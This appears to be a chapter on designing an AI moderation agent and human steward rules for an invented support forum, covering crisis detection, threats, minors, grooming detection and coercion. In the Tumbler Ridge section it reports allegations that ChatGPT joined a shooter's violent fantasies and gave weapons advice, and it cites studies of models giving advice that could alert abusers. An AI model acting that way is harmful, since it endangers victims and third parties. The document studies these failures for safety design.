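An earlier attempt to detect suicidal messages failed because of who received the alerts. Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline, launched an app called Samaritans Radar on 29 October 2014. People who signed up received an email whenever someone they followed on Twitter posted a phrase such as "hate myself" or "tired of being alone". The people who posted the tweets had not agreed to this and did not know which of their followers used the app.

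Samaritans hoped that friends would offer support. Critics, including people with mental health problems, pointed out that a stalker could sign up as easily as a friend and learn when a victim was at their lowest. Samaritans suspended the app on 7 November, nine days after launch, and closed it permanently the following March. People objected to a program that picked out tweets from their worst moments and sent them to unvetted followers, even though the tweets were public. On the invented forum, alerts go only to stewards, and members learn about the detector when they join.

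From 2017, Facebook used a classifier to look for posts that suggested suicidal thoughts and alerted its own trained reviewers, who decided whether to offer resources or contact emergency services. The classifier also used the comments under a post, because friends who ask "Are you OK?" may know something the post doesn't reveal. Facebook's engineers trained it on posts that users had reported but reviewers had judged harmless, to help it recognise exaggeration. In November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year.

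That figure does not show how many of the 3,500 were in danger, how many wanted the visit or how many people the system missed. In 2019, Barnett and Torous called in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* for more transparency about the programme. Facebook did not offer the detection in the European Union, where privacy law is stricter. A forum that copies the arrangement should record what happened after each alert, as far as the member is willing to say.

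### Detecting a message and predicting a death

A detector that recognises suicidal messages cannot necessarily predict who will attempt suicide. Models have predicted suicide poorly, even with medical records that no forum has. Belsher and colleagues reviewed 64 prediction models in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2019. Most models looked accurate by the usual overall measures, but typically at most 1% of the people they flagged as likely to die by suicide did so.

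Machine learning does not reliably predict suicide or self-harm. In a 2025 *PLOS Medicine* paper, Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies covering more than 35 million medical records. Of the people whom the algorithms classed as high-risk, about 6% later died by suicide and fewer than 20% returned to health services after harming themselves. More than half of those who later died by suicide or sought treatment for self-harm had been classed as low-risk. Partnership on AI likewise describes the predictive power of any such assessment as low.

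These studies mostly tested predictions over months or years, and a message about tonight is a different sort of evidence. A steward can also ask Tom what he meant, which a model of medical records can't do. But the results are a good reason not to give each member a lasting risk score. Many people who were never going to harm themselves would carry high scores, and a tired steward might leave an alert until morning because the member's score was low.

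An alert is correct if the member says that she was thinking about suicide but is safe now, even though no attempt followed. If the forum counted it as a false alarm, its detector would gradually learn to ignore people like her.

### Threats to other people

Suppose a member writes, "My old manager is going to pay for what he did. I know where he parks." The manager is not a member and has not seen the message, so he cannot ask for help. The member who wrote it may not want help. A steward may have to go to the police, which could protect the manager but could also bring armed officers to the home of someone who was only venting.

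A case in Canada shows how hard this decision is. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, at a home and a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system had detected the account and that people had then reviewed it. Van Dort (2026) reports in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that about a dozen staff reviewed the posts. They found no "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI did not tell the police until after the attack.

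The software had passed the case to people, as it should have. In Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*, Canada's culture minister, Marc Miller, calls the failure "fundamentally a human error". But the staff may have applied the test of imminence correctly, since the attack was still almost eight months away when they reviewed the account. If so, the fault lay in the test, which gave them no reason to act on a danger that was serious but not immediate. Nobody can know whether a referral in June would have prevented the attack.

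OpenAI has since loosened the test. O'Leary wrote that a case can now qualify even if the user never mentions a target, means or timing, and that OpenAI would refer the same account today. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, referrals to local support and regular reviews of the thresholds its detectors use. After discovering that the attacker had evaded the ban with a second account, it promised to improve its detection of such evasion.

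OpenAI had made some of these changes before the attack became public. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer questions about exactly when. The timing matters because a company that loosens its test could also recheck the cases it decided under the old one. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon later asked for such a review, covering every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year.

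British Columbia and a school district have sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to warn the police, according to The Boundary Sentinel's *B.C. sues OpenAI over alleged failure to warn police*. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a magazine investigation alleging that ChatGPT also joined in violent fantasies and gave the attacker advice about weapon accessories. If that is true, reporting her would not have been enough, because the program should also have stopped replying.

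### What carries over to a community

ChatGPT's conversations were private, so only OpenAI could have noticed the danger in them. On a forum, other members can see a threat and report it, and some may know the author or the person under threat. A steward can also ask the author what is going on. This makes it easier to tell a threat from a bad mood.

In other respects a forum is worse off. Its stewards are volunteers without training in assessing threats, they may know the author only by a nickname, and they have no team of experts to consult. They may also like the author, which could make them slow to take a threat seriously.

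The ban is probably the most useful warning, because it kept the attacker from using one account but did not make her less dangerous, and she had a second account. On the invented forum, a ban would also remove the member from the only place where stewards could see what he wrote next. The stewards therefore treat removal and referral as separate decisions. Before hiding a threat, they save a copy with its time and thread, since the police may need it. Bill C-34 would require large social media services to keep content that incites violence for a year after they block it.

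### When to tell the police

New York University's Center on Tech Policy has proposed a framework that separates what a chatbot company handles itself from what it reports to the government. As summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911*, companies refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the government after a human has reviewed them. They use their own discretion when content is concerning but not clearly illegal. In cases linked to a personal crisis, they may direct the user to 988 instead.

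Companies would have to publish and follow an escalation policy, but would not have to monitor everything. They would be judged on whether they had carried out the policy in good faith, so a reasonable decision that turned out badly would not automatically count against them. The framework is weakest in the middle cases, which it leaves to the company's discretion. If OpenAI's staff were right that they had seen no imminent plan, the Tumbler Ridge account would have been one of these cases, and the framework would not have required a referral.

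European law sets a lower threshold for reporting. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers hosting services, which store content for their users. A service that becomes aware of information raising a suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities and provide all relevant information. The danger need not be imminent, because the duty covers crimes that have already happened, are under way or are likely to happen.

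The Act's exemptions for small companies do not apply to Article 18, although a forum run entirely by volunteers may not count as a service under the Act. It is also unclear whether a forum becomes aware of a threat when its software raises an alert or only when a steward reads it. Article 18 applies only when a crime is suspected, so it would not normally cover a member who threatens only his own life.

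Under Canada's Bill C-34, a new commission would issue guidelines on when services should notify the police. CityNews reported that the bill was still in committee in November 2026.

| Rule | When the police should hear of a threat | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Credible and imminent planning | Company policy |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Possible imminent violence, even without a stated target, means or timing | Company policy |
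| NYU framework | A credible, specific and imminent threat, after human review | Proposal |
| Bill C-34 | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury to another person | Guidelines, if the bill passes |
| Article 18 | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety | Binding in the EU |

### The case against low thresholds

If a missed killing is 1,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, the two-line rule is to call the police whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 in 1,000. Near that threshold, about 999 of every 1,000 visits would be needless. Some would frighten people who were already ill, and a few could end in violence.

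In TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma warns that monitoring tools could flag minority groups more often. The AI safety researcher Fazl Barez argues that current technology cannot reliably tell a novelist planning a fictional murder from someone planning a real one, and that only patterns across several sessions can reveal a credible threat.

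The calculation also leaves out people who stop writing. The invented forum receives about 730 real crisis signals a year. If news of police visits silenced only 5% of the people sending them, about 36 calls for help a year would never appear, and no adjustment to the detector could recover them. The 5% is a guess, because the article reports a fear that monitoring will deter people but doesn't measure the effect. Still, a support forum has more to lose from this than most places.

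A low threshold for human review does not require a low threshold for calling the police. A steward can read every possible threat and still refer very few to the police, because there are intermediate steps, such as asking the author what he meant, talking to someone who knows him or seeking advice from a crisis service. The Express Tribune's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) describes a tool under development in New Zealand that would direct chatbot users with violent extremist tendencies to human and automated support. It is too early to say whether the tool works, but it would give companies an option other than a ban or a call to the police.

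Openness about police reporting may make people less likely to stay silent. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues for making AI companies more transparent instead of having them report more users. Bill C-34 would make large social media services disclose any criteria they use for notifying the police, though they could not tell a user about a particular report. A forum can also keep individual reports confidential, but it should tell members in advance what would make a steward call the police, so that someone who writes about despair need not fear that it will lead to a police visit.

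On the invented forum, a steward calls the police at once if an attack seems under way or imminent. Otherwise the steward looks for an identifiable target and some sign of preparation, but does not require a specific date. The message about the manager's parking space meets both conditions unless the author can quickly explain it. If he had written only that he hated his manager, the steward would message him privately, leave his account open and check the thread again the next day.

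## Cases that involve minors

Kit, a new member of the invented forum, turns down an invitation to a video call because of "exams on Monday". Kit might be 15, a university student or a teacher with exams to mark. A steward can often recognise a crisis signal by reading a message closely, but even a close reading of this message wouldn't establish whether Kit is a minor. A forum where people use nicknames needs rules for members whose age is unknown.

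### When nobody knows a member's age

The forum could treat every member of uncertain age as a minor, estimate people's ages, or lower its escalation thresholds where children are likely to be.

Treating uncertain members as minors requires no extra data, but it takes up the stewards' time. Suppose 60 of the 200 daily cases involve such members and all 60 go to stewards. Of the 98 judgements left after the crisis alerts, only 38 would remain for everyone else. The rule is also dangerous, because an adult who wants to reach children would benefit from being treated as a child. The forum therefore protects members of unknown age as it would children when they deal with the agent, but restricts them as it would adults when they approach someone who is probably a child. For example, they cannot start a private conversation with Kit.

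Estimating age usually means asking for a photograph of the member's face. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a test of six programs that do this. The best average error on a set of visa photos was 3.1 years, compared with 4.3 years in 2014, and errors were almost always larger for women's faces. If errors of that size follow a bell curve and are equally likely in both directions, the choice of cutoff has these effects:

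| The forum accepts as adults those who look at least | 16-year-olds it accepts as adults | 22-year-olds it treats as possible minors |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 30% | 15% |
| 21 | 10% | 40% |
| 25 | 1% | 78% |

Newer programs may do better, and their errors for teenagers may be smaller than the average for all ages. But a higher cutoff will always catch more children while also flagging more young adults, who then have to prove their age some other way. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, requires a facial age estimate before users can chat more freely. The same requirement could do more harm on a support forum, where some members joined because nobody there knows their face.

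Writing is a poor substitute for a photograph when judging someone's age because, as noted earlier, a language model's stated confidence in its judgment does not reliably indicate whether it is right. Tools built for the purpose also make mistakes. Meta's "adult classifier" looks for users who may be lying about their age. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives US companies' reports of child abuse, complained that Meta had failed to deal with the tool's false positives. NCMEC did not include an error rate in its complaint.

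Lowering the escalation threshold only on boards where minors are likely to post avoids having to judge which members are minors. Suppose the invented forum has a board about coping with school that receives 1,000 messages a day. If a lower threshold there raises false alerts from 0.1% to 0.5% of messages, stewards get five a day instead of one, which they can manage. But children also post on other boards, and Kit has never visited this one. The forum still uses the lower threshold there, believes members who say they are under 18, and does not ask for photographs.

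### Which cases go straight to a steward

So far, all cases that involve minors have bypassed the agent. Three invented cases show that this rule is too broad.

| Situation | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A child breaks an ordinary rule | Kit posts a referral link for a pill organiser | The agent may send a fixed private reminder |
| A child is at risk | Kit writes, "My stepfather takes my medication away when he's angry" | The case goes straight to a steward |
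| An adult seeks out children | A member called Dan asks four young members which school they attend | The case goes straight to a steward |

The message about the stepfather clearly justifies a full bypass. A generated reply might promise to keep a secret that a steward will have to report, or ask leading questions that later weaken the child's evidence. The stepfather might also read the reply on Kit's phone. Sending Dan a reminder about personal questions would warn him that someone had noticed, and he could delete his messages or move to another app before a steward saw them.

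The agent can respond to the referral link without asking a steward. The argument for always asking first holds only if an automated response would do more harm than taking up a steward's time, whether or not the case is real. A private note that the forum doesn't allow referral links solves most of the problem and does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary. Sending every such case to a steward would leave stewards less time for children in danger.

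There are still reasons to limit what the agent may do. A child may take a reprimand harder than an adult would, or start to treat the agent as a friend. On the invented forum, the agent may therefore send a probable minor only reminders that stewards wrote in advance. It may not mediate, reply to the minor in public or restrict them. If Kit answers the reminder with "please don't tell my stepfather", the check for bypass categories runs first and a steward takes over.

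### Grooming and the Sentinel system

*Grooming* means gaining a child's trust in order to exploit them, and it often begins with friendly messages that would be harmless from somebody else. Suppose Dan asks Kit, a young member, about school, then about parents, then whether Kit uses another app, and does the same with three other young members. The question about school could be innocent on its own, but the sequence indicates grooming. An agent that scores each message separately could miss it.

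Roblox (2025) built a system called Sentinel to find such sequences in its chat. It works in four steps.

1. The software converts each message into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It compares the embedding with two collections. One holds chat from users with long, clean records, and the other holds about 13,000 examples from conversations in which moderators had confirmed that a child was in danger. A message closer to the harmful examples gets a higher risk score, and the software ignores messages that resemble neither collection.
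3. It tracks how each user's scores are distributed over time.
4. If the pattern looks dangerous, it alerts a human analyst, who investigates.

Roblox gives "Where are you from?" as an example of a question that resembles its collection of harmful messages. Roblox brings in an analyst when such questions form a continuing pattern, not after a single one.

The third step uses *skewness*, which measures how far a few extreme values stretch one side of a distribution. Suppose Ines and Dan each send 100 messages with an average risk score of 0.10. Half of Ines's messages score 0.05 and half score 0.15, so her skewness is 0. Ninety-five of Dan's score 0.06 and five score 0.86, so his skewness is about 4.1, a difference the average would hide. Sending twice as many messages in the same proportions would not change either person's skewness, so the measure does not penalise people for sending more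 messages.

Skewness alone can miss a user who sends many high-scoring messages. If half of Dan's messages scored 0.86, his skewness would be 0 as well. Roblox also flags users whose messages strongly match the harmful examples, which should cover this case.

Roblox users send about 6.1 billion chat messages a day. In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped the company make about 1,200 reports to NCMEC, or one for roughly every 900 million messages. With a base rate that low, the analysts are essential. They are typically former CIA or FBI agents and other specialists, and their decisions also supply new examples for the two collections. The reports show that Sentinel finds some cases, but its accuracy is unclear because Roblox does not disclose how many people its analysts cleared or how many offenders the system missed.

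Roblox released Sentinel as open-source software while facing lawsuits over child safety. *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (The Star, 2025) mentions one from Iowa, which alleges that a 13-year-old girl met an adult predator through the platform. NCMEC has complained that Roblox reports far fewer cases of *sadistic online exploitation*, in which groups push children into acts such as self-harm, than the public does. Roblox (2026) replied that it had received only totals from NCMEC and could not check the cases. It added that an offender who merely suggests moving to another app breaks its rules, but that this probably isn't something it can report.

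On any forum, a suggestion to move to another app may be the last message the stewards see. The agent on the invented forum therefore raises an alert the first time an adult invites a probable child to another app, rather than waiting for a pattern.

A small forum could also try Sentinel itself. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools, describes a second version that shows reviewers what caused an alert and lets teams test it on their own labelled messages. Testing would matter on a support forum because people often ask where someone is from, since sick pay and prescriptions differ between countries, and these questions could trigger false alerts. Volunteers also lack the analysts' training, so they would need to know in advance which police unit or child protection service to call.

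Some abuse happens too fast for a pattern to build up. In *sextortion*, an offender obtains a sexual image of the victim and threatens to publish it unless the victim sends money or more images. In a 2022 case in Michigan, a 17-year-old boy killed himself less than six hours after the blackmailers began. A child who mentions such a threat needs a steward immediately, and the case is also a possible crisis signal. The steward can tell the child that they are not to blame, that they should keep the messages and that paying rarely ends the demands. NCMEC's free Take It Down service can help to get the images removed. (Threats and pressure between adults raise other questions, which the next section takes up.)

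### Single mentions, patterns and parents

Parents and professionals disagree about how much evidence should trigger a response. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology in the United States, after five pilot interviews. Participants read excerpts from real conversations between young people and AI characters on Character.ai, then explained what worried them and what they would want done.

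Parents tended to rate a conversation as high-risk after one alarming sign, such as flirting or a mention of suicide. Experts asked whether it recurred, intensified or went on for a long time. Many parents wanted alerts about sex, drugs and bullying as well as crises. Most experts would involve parents only in a crisis, because teenagers who feel watched stop confiding and some parents overreact. One expert did say that any mention of suicide should be reported, as it would be in counselling.

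The study is small and concerns private chats with AI characters, and the young people were not asked what they wanted. Its two groups may also be answering different questions. One alarming message is enough reason for a trained person to look, since that takes a few minutes. Telling a parent can lose the child's trust, or endanger the child if the parent is the problem. In the invented forum, one mention is therefore enough to alert a steward. The steward involves a parent only in a crisis or when there is a repeated pattern, and never involves a parent whom the child has described as a threat.

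Instagram has set a trigger between those two positions. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) describes alerts sent to parents when their teenager repeatedly searches for terms about suicide or self-harm. The alerts began in four countries and became available worldwide in August 2026. They cover only families who have turned on parental supervision, and both parent and teenager learn about them beforehand. Instagram already blocks such searches, including the first, and shows helplines instead.

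Meta set the trigger after analysing how people search on Instagram and consulting its advisory group on suicide and self-harm. It chose "a few searches within a short period of time" but has not published the number or the period, so outsiders cannot check the threshold. Meta accepts that some alerts will be false alarms, but worries that parents will stop paying attention if they get too many. The two-line rule involves the same trade-off. Meta plans similar alerts for teenagers' conversations with its AI.

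A forum should be slow to copy Instagram's alerts, which go to a parent who has already linked an account to the teenager's. The invented forum's stewards don't know who Kit's parents are, and Kit's statement that "my stepfather takes my medication away" is a good reason not to find out by writing to the household. Asking Kit which adult they trust is a better start.

### Reporting abuse to the authorities

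US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC once they know about it. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the enticement of children. Providers do not have to search for any of this. A volunteer forum may count as a provider if it stores members' messages, so its stewards should get legal advice before a case arises.

In the US, whether police need a warrant to open a file that a company reports can depend on whether a person at the company opened it first. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies, and police can usually repeat a private party's search without a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known abuse images, but no employee had opened them. A police officer then opened them without a warrant. The Court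 of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled the search unlawful because the officer learned more from the images than Google had.

The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree and have allowed the police to open such files without a warrant, because a match with a known image leaves almost no doubt about the contents. In 2024, the Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth that police need a warrant, but it let the evidence stand because the officers had acted in good faith. A forum's report should therefore state whether a steward opened the file. At most one steward should open it, because such images are distressing and passing copies to colleagues could itself be a crime.

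In the European Union, the question of human review arises earlier, because privacy law normally prevents messaging and email services from scanning private communications. A temporary exception let them scan voluntarily for child sexual abuse, but it lapsed on 3 April 2026 after the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*, 2026). The Council adopted a new exception on 23 July (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026), and it runs until 3 April 2028 (CADE Project, *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*, 2026).

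The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) requires a human to confirm a case before a company reports it if the case involves the solicitation of children or an image that nobody has previously identified as abuse. Software may report a match with a known abuse image without human confirmation. Police in parts of the US could still need a warrant after an automated match that satisfies the EU rule.

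Under the exception, software that looks for solicitation may use only relevant key indicators and objective risk factors, such as an age difference and the likely involvement of a child. Those two factors are hard to assess on a forum that doesn't know its members' ages. Software that scans text may detect suspicious patterns but must not be able to "deduce the substance of the content". A language model that reads and summarises private messages would probably fail that test. The exception also excludes end-to-end encrypted messages and audio. Because it concerns private communications, it matters mainly to forums where members can message each other privately.

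The permanent law was still under negotiation in early December 2026. A German news report, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026), says negotiators planned to finish on 8 December but might not. The Council and the Commission wanted to make voluntary scanning permanent, while Parliament wanted mandatory scanning aimed at suspects. More than 600 scientists had signed a letter opposing permanent voluntary scanning.

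### Wrongful accusations

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied them to Google's servers, where software flagged them. Google closed his account and reported him. *The New York Times* reported in 2022 that the police had investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore the account, and he lost years of email, contacts and photos. A father in Houston went through almost the same thing that month.

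Human review did not prevent the mistake. Google told the newspaper that its reviewers had looked at the San Francisco photos and seen no rash or redness, but the reviewers had not seen the nurse's request. The EU's rule on human confirmation would have made no difference, because a person had already confirmed the mistake. A chance for the father to explain before the account closed for good might have helped, as might a way to reverse the decision once the police had cleared him.

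Social media users have faced similar accusations. BBC News reported in July 2025 that Instagram had told three users it was permanently closing their accounts over child sexual exploitation, then reinstated the accounts after journalists raised their cases. Users blamed automated moderation, though Meta did not confirm the cause. On the invented forum, a steward may immediately separate two members' accounts as a temporary measure, but nobody announces the reason.

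Unreviewed reports can also overwhelm the investigators who receive them. Amazon's AI division made about 1.1 million reports to NCMEC in 2025. When people later reviewed them, Amazon found that 99.6% were false positives and only 4,376 showed confirmed abuse (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, 2026). The software had flagged material from the public web, so the reports were not accusations against customers. But every report added to the workload of a system meant for finding children, and none included a location or a suspect. Amazon now has people check such material before reporting it.

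Accurate reports can also be useless. NCMEC complained to Senator Chuck Grassley about eight companies that together made more than 17 million reports in 2025. Only 4% of the reports from the dating app Grindr contained any location. More than 80% of the Snapchat reports that police gave feedback on were not actionable. Meta replied that the facts gave "a more complete and nuanced picture" than NCMEC's letter. By August, according to the committee Grassley chairs, NCMEC said all eight had significantly improved their reporting.

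Extra detail can also make a report less useful. Roblox had sent reports that listed several children's accounts without making clear which child was the victim, and it acknowledged that extra material without context could distract the police. It has since begun to label background material separately, and it told Grassley in a later letter that it had changed its reporting threshold to reduce "noise". A steward who reports Dan should therefore start by stating which account is his, which is the child's, what he asked for and when, and should attach the rest of the thread.

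NCMEC also found 11 cases in which Meta failed to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts. A child who is being abused may also be at risk of self-harm, so the steward checks whether Kit is safe tonight before starting the report about Dan.

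## Cases that involve coercion

Leah, a member of the invented forum, reports that her partner Neil, also a member, makes her show him every private message she receives. The next morning she withdraws the report: "I was overtired. He only worries about me." If the agent took the withdrawal at face value, it would close the case.

*Coercion* is pressure that makes a person's visible consent unreliable. Leah may have changed her mind, Neil may have told her what to write, or he may have written it himself on her phone. The message would look the same in all three cases. Coercion also defeats the agent's safeguards. For example, mediation starts only when both members accept, and Leah would accept if Neil told her to.

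| Form | Invented example | What gives the pressure its force |
|---|---|---|
| Control by a partner | Neil reads all of Leah's messages | He pays for her phone and knows her passcode |
| Blackmail | A member sends money every month to someone who knows about his diagnosis | His employer does not know about it |
| Pressure by a group or its leader | The founder of a private diet group has members post that they stopped their medication by choice | Anyone who refuses loses their only friends |
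| A network that demands self-harm | A member posts a photo of fresh cuts | Strangers threaten to publish an earlier photo |

*Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) uses Evan Stark's term *coercive control* for a lasting pattern in which someone watches a partner, cuts them off from other people and sets rules for them, until they have little freedom left. Neil's request to see all of the messages is closer to a rule than a request to see one would have been, since he might have asked for one just because he was jealous that day.

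### Why coercion is hard to see in text

Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018), in *A Stalker’s Paradise*, held focus groups with 39 survivors of partner abuse in New York and interviewed 50 professionals who work with survivors. An attorney told them that abusers post threats in a sort of code that the victim understands and outsiders miss. If Neil replied "Remember Brighton?" to one of Leah's posts, a steward would probably assume he meant a holiday, even if Leah recognized it as a threat.

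Abusers also used victims' accounts to impersonate them, so a calm post or a withdrawn complaint may not come from the victim. Other victims deliberately stay quiet. One attorney described a client who tolerated harassment because she thought reporting it would put her in more danger.

A victim may also sincerely defend the coercer. Chang and colleagues wrote a message in which a woman says that her boyfriend wants to track her phone and that she was wrong to refuse, and asks for help with an apology letter accepting all the blame. They sent versions of it to seven language models in nine languages and collected 3,528 replies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to write the letter in every language. The other five declined outright in 70% of their English replies and 20% of their Chinese ones.

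In English, these five models described the tracking as control in only 54% to 64% of replies, depending on the boyfriend's stated motive. A model might do better if asked directly whether a message described coercion. But this message spelled out the tracking, the pressure and the self-blame, and most forum posts would give far less detail.

A limited search found no tested detector for coercion between members of an online community. Two recent benchmarks cover manipulation by AI models. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, 2025) tests whether models can recognise manipulative AI output, and *CogManip* (2026) measures how models manipulate simulated users. Neither shows whether an agent would notice the coercion in Neil's case.

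The invented forum therefore relies on a short list of signs. Either of these is enough to alert a steward:

- A member mentions that someone else reads their messages, holds their phone, money or medication, or decides whom they may talk to.
- Someone threatens to reveal a member's secret or to have a group expel them unless they comply.

Weaker signs count only in combination. They include deleting many old posts at once, suddenly defending a person the member had complained about, and having someone else answer questions meant for the member. Withdrawn reports are rare enough that a steward can reread every one. Leah's case would stay open whatever she wrote the next day, because her first report contained a strong sign. Her case would not meet any rule on this list if she had never reported anything and had posted only about fatigue.

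### How the usual interventions backfire

Suppose Leah writes in a thread that she may reply late because Neil keeps her phone in the evenings. Neil answers, "We agreed not to discuss our life with strangers." The agent's ordinary bands give it several options that look reasonable.

The agent could post a public reminder that members should not pressure each other. Although the reminder names nobody, Neil knows which message prompted it, and that evening he asks Leah who she has been talking to.

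It could warn Neil privately. He then deletes his messages and makes the same demands at home, where no steward can read them.

The agent could send Leah a friendly message asking whether everything is all right. The message arrives while Neil has her phone. Of the 89 people in the study by Freed and colleagues, 20 described abusers who had bought and paid for the victim's device, and 28 described victims who had shared their passwords while the relationship was still good. Even an innocent notification can lead to harassment. One case manager described an abuser who harassed the victim more because he could see that his messages had been read.

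Mediation may be the worst option, because the agent would ask Leah to state her complaint to the person she is afraid of.

Security advice can backfire in the same way. In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) put 50 questions from a Reddit community about stalking to three general-purpose models and two chatbots built for survivors. Of the 250 answers, 19.6% contained advice that could increase the danger, alert the abuser or destroy evidence. Three of the five systems suggested unblocking an abusive Facebook contact to recover old messages, without considering the risk of renewed contact.

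The researchers collected these answers in September 2025, and newer models may do better. They also counted an answer as damaging if it contained even one such recommendation, however good the rest was. But an earlier study, *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two specialised chatbots with prompts that stressed survivors' safety, and 60% of the answers still left out critical safety warnings.

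These studies judged the advice by what it could lead to and did not follow anyone who took it. They also tested answers to people who had asked for help. So although the danger is well documented, we don't know how often an unrequested message from a forum would provoke an abuser.

### Rules for a silent handover

The invented forum has four rules for these cases.

1. The agent makes no visible response. It does not reply, warn, hide, slow or restrict anything because of the suspected coercion.
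2. The handover is silent. A steward gets the alert, but no label, notification or change of account status tells members about it.
3. Stewards contact the member only through a channel that the member has chosen.
4. The software saves the evidence at once, outside the members' accounts.

The first rule also turns off the fixed helpline message for unopened crisis alerts. If a life is in immediate danger, a steward still calls emergency services, as for any crisis signal. If a blackmailer posts an intimate image, the agent may hide it under the forum's general ban on such images. Hiding the image reveals little, because the agent would do so no matter who posted it.

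Stewards also have to stay silent when one member asks about another. Neil might write that he is worried about Leah and ask whether she has contacted the stewards. Tabassum and colleagues found 242 questions about technology and abuse in posts by people who seemed to want help abusing someone, compared with 2,797 from victims. Stewards on the invented forum therefore never tell one member whether another has an open case.

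The third rule is modelled on a clinic in New York. *Clinical Computer Security for Victims of Intimate Partner Violence* (Havron, Freed and colleagues, 2019) describes how the clinic offered survivors face-to-face consultations about their devices and accounts. The team communicated with clients only through the professional who had referred them, even to book an appointment. It warned clients that taking printed advice home could reveal the visit.

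In its consultations, the team found possible spyware, compromised accounts or risky settings for 23 of 44 clients. Before fixing these problems, the team encouraged clients to make a safety plan with a professional who knew their history, because removing an abuser's access can provoke violence. One paralegal said leaving spyware in place would sometimes be the better choice. A volunteer steward should be at least as cautious, and should ask a domestic violence service for advice before suggesting that Leah change her password.

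On the invented forum, all members choose a channel for sensitive matters when they join, so having one does not single anyone out. They might choose a work address, a friend, a support worker or no contact. The software never displays the choice again, because Neil could otherwise find it in Leah's account. The steward's first message does not mention the case, and the steward continues only if the reply includes a word that Leah chose when she joined.

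A well-chosen channel can stop being safe. *Stories from survivors* (Matthews, Woelfer and colleagues, 2017) divides survivors' use of technology into three phases: physical control, escape and life apart. A friend's address might be safe while Leah lives with Neil but unsafe after she leaves, if he starts questioning her friends. Stewards therefore ask her each time whether they may use the channel again.

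The fourth rule matters because an abuser who can open the victim's account can delete its contents. Nine survivors told Freed and colleagues that their abuser had found and deleted evidence they had collected. But Havron and colleagues warn that an abuser's lawyers might demand written case notes through a court. The forum saves the messages, account names and times, and keeps the stewards' guesses about the relationship out of the file.

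Most participants in both New York studies had already left their abusers. Only one in each study still lived with the abuser, so the studies provide the least evidence about someone in Leah's position. The consultations also had no comparison group, and a limited search found no trial of a silent handover on a forum. The four rules are a cautious inference from this research.

### Networks that push members into self-harm

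In March 2025 the FBI warned of a sharp increase in activity by "764" and similar online networks. Their members first build a trusting or romantic relationship with the victim. They then use threats and blackmail to make the victim produce sexual images, hurt an animal or self-harm on camera, and they circulate the footage to keep control. Many aim to make the victim die by suicide on a live stream.

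Most known victims are between 10 and 17, but the FBI stresses that adults can be targets too. The networks look for people with depression, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts, so support forums are an obvious place for them to search.

A blackmailer's first demand can be small. ClickOrlando's *FBI warns violent online networks are targeting children* (2026) describes how a victim makes a minor cut and wants to hide it from their parents. The blackmailer then threatens to reveal it unless the victim does something worse. The threat works largely because the victim is ashamed, so a public warning about a self-harm photo could strengthen the blackmailer's hold over them.

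Removing the victim from the forum for breaking its rules would be a worse mistake, because the networks try to isolate their victims. On the invented forum, a steward who sees such a photo considers whether someone demanded it. If someone did, the case is also a crisis signal, and the steward responds to the danger to life first.

The FBI's list of warning signs is of limited use to stewards. Most of the signs, such as scars in patterns, long sleeves in hot weather or a pet that avoids its owner, are visible only to people at home. On a forum, a steward might notice a member who talks about death, or who seems both infatuated with and afraid of a new online friend.

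The coercer may also be young. CyberScoop reports FBI warnings about The Com, a set of interconnected criminal networks whose thousands of members are typically between 11 and 25. If the forum banned a suspected member of such a network immediately, he could carry out his threats in revenge, and the victim would be the first to suffer. The steward saves the usernames, messages and images' locations, reports them to the police and asks for advice before closing the account. (Images of children need the special care described in the previous section.)

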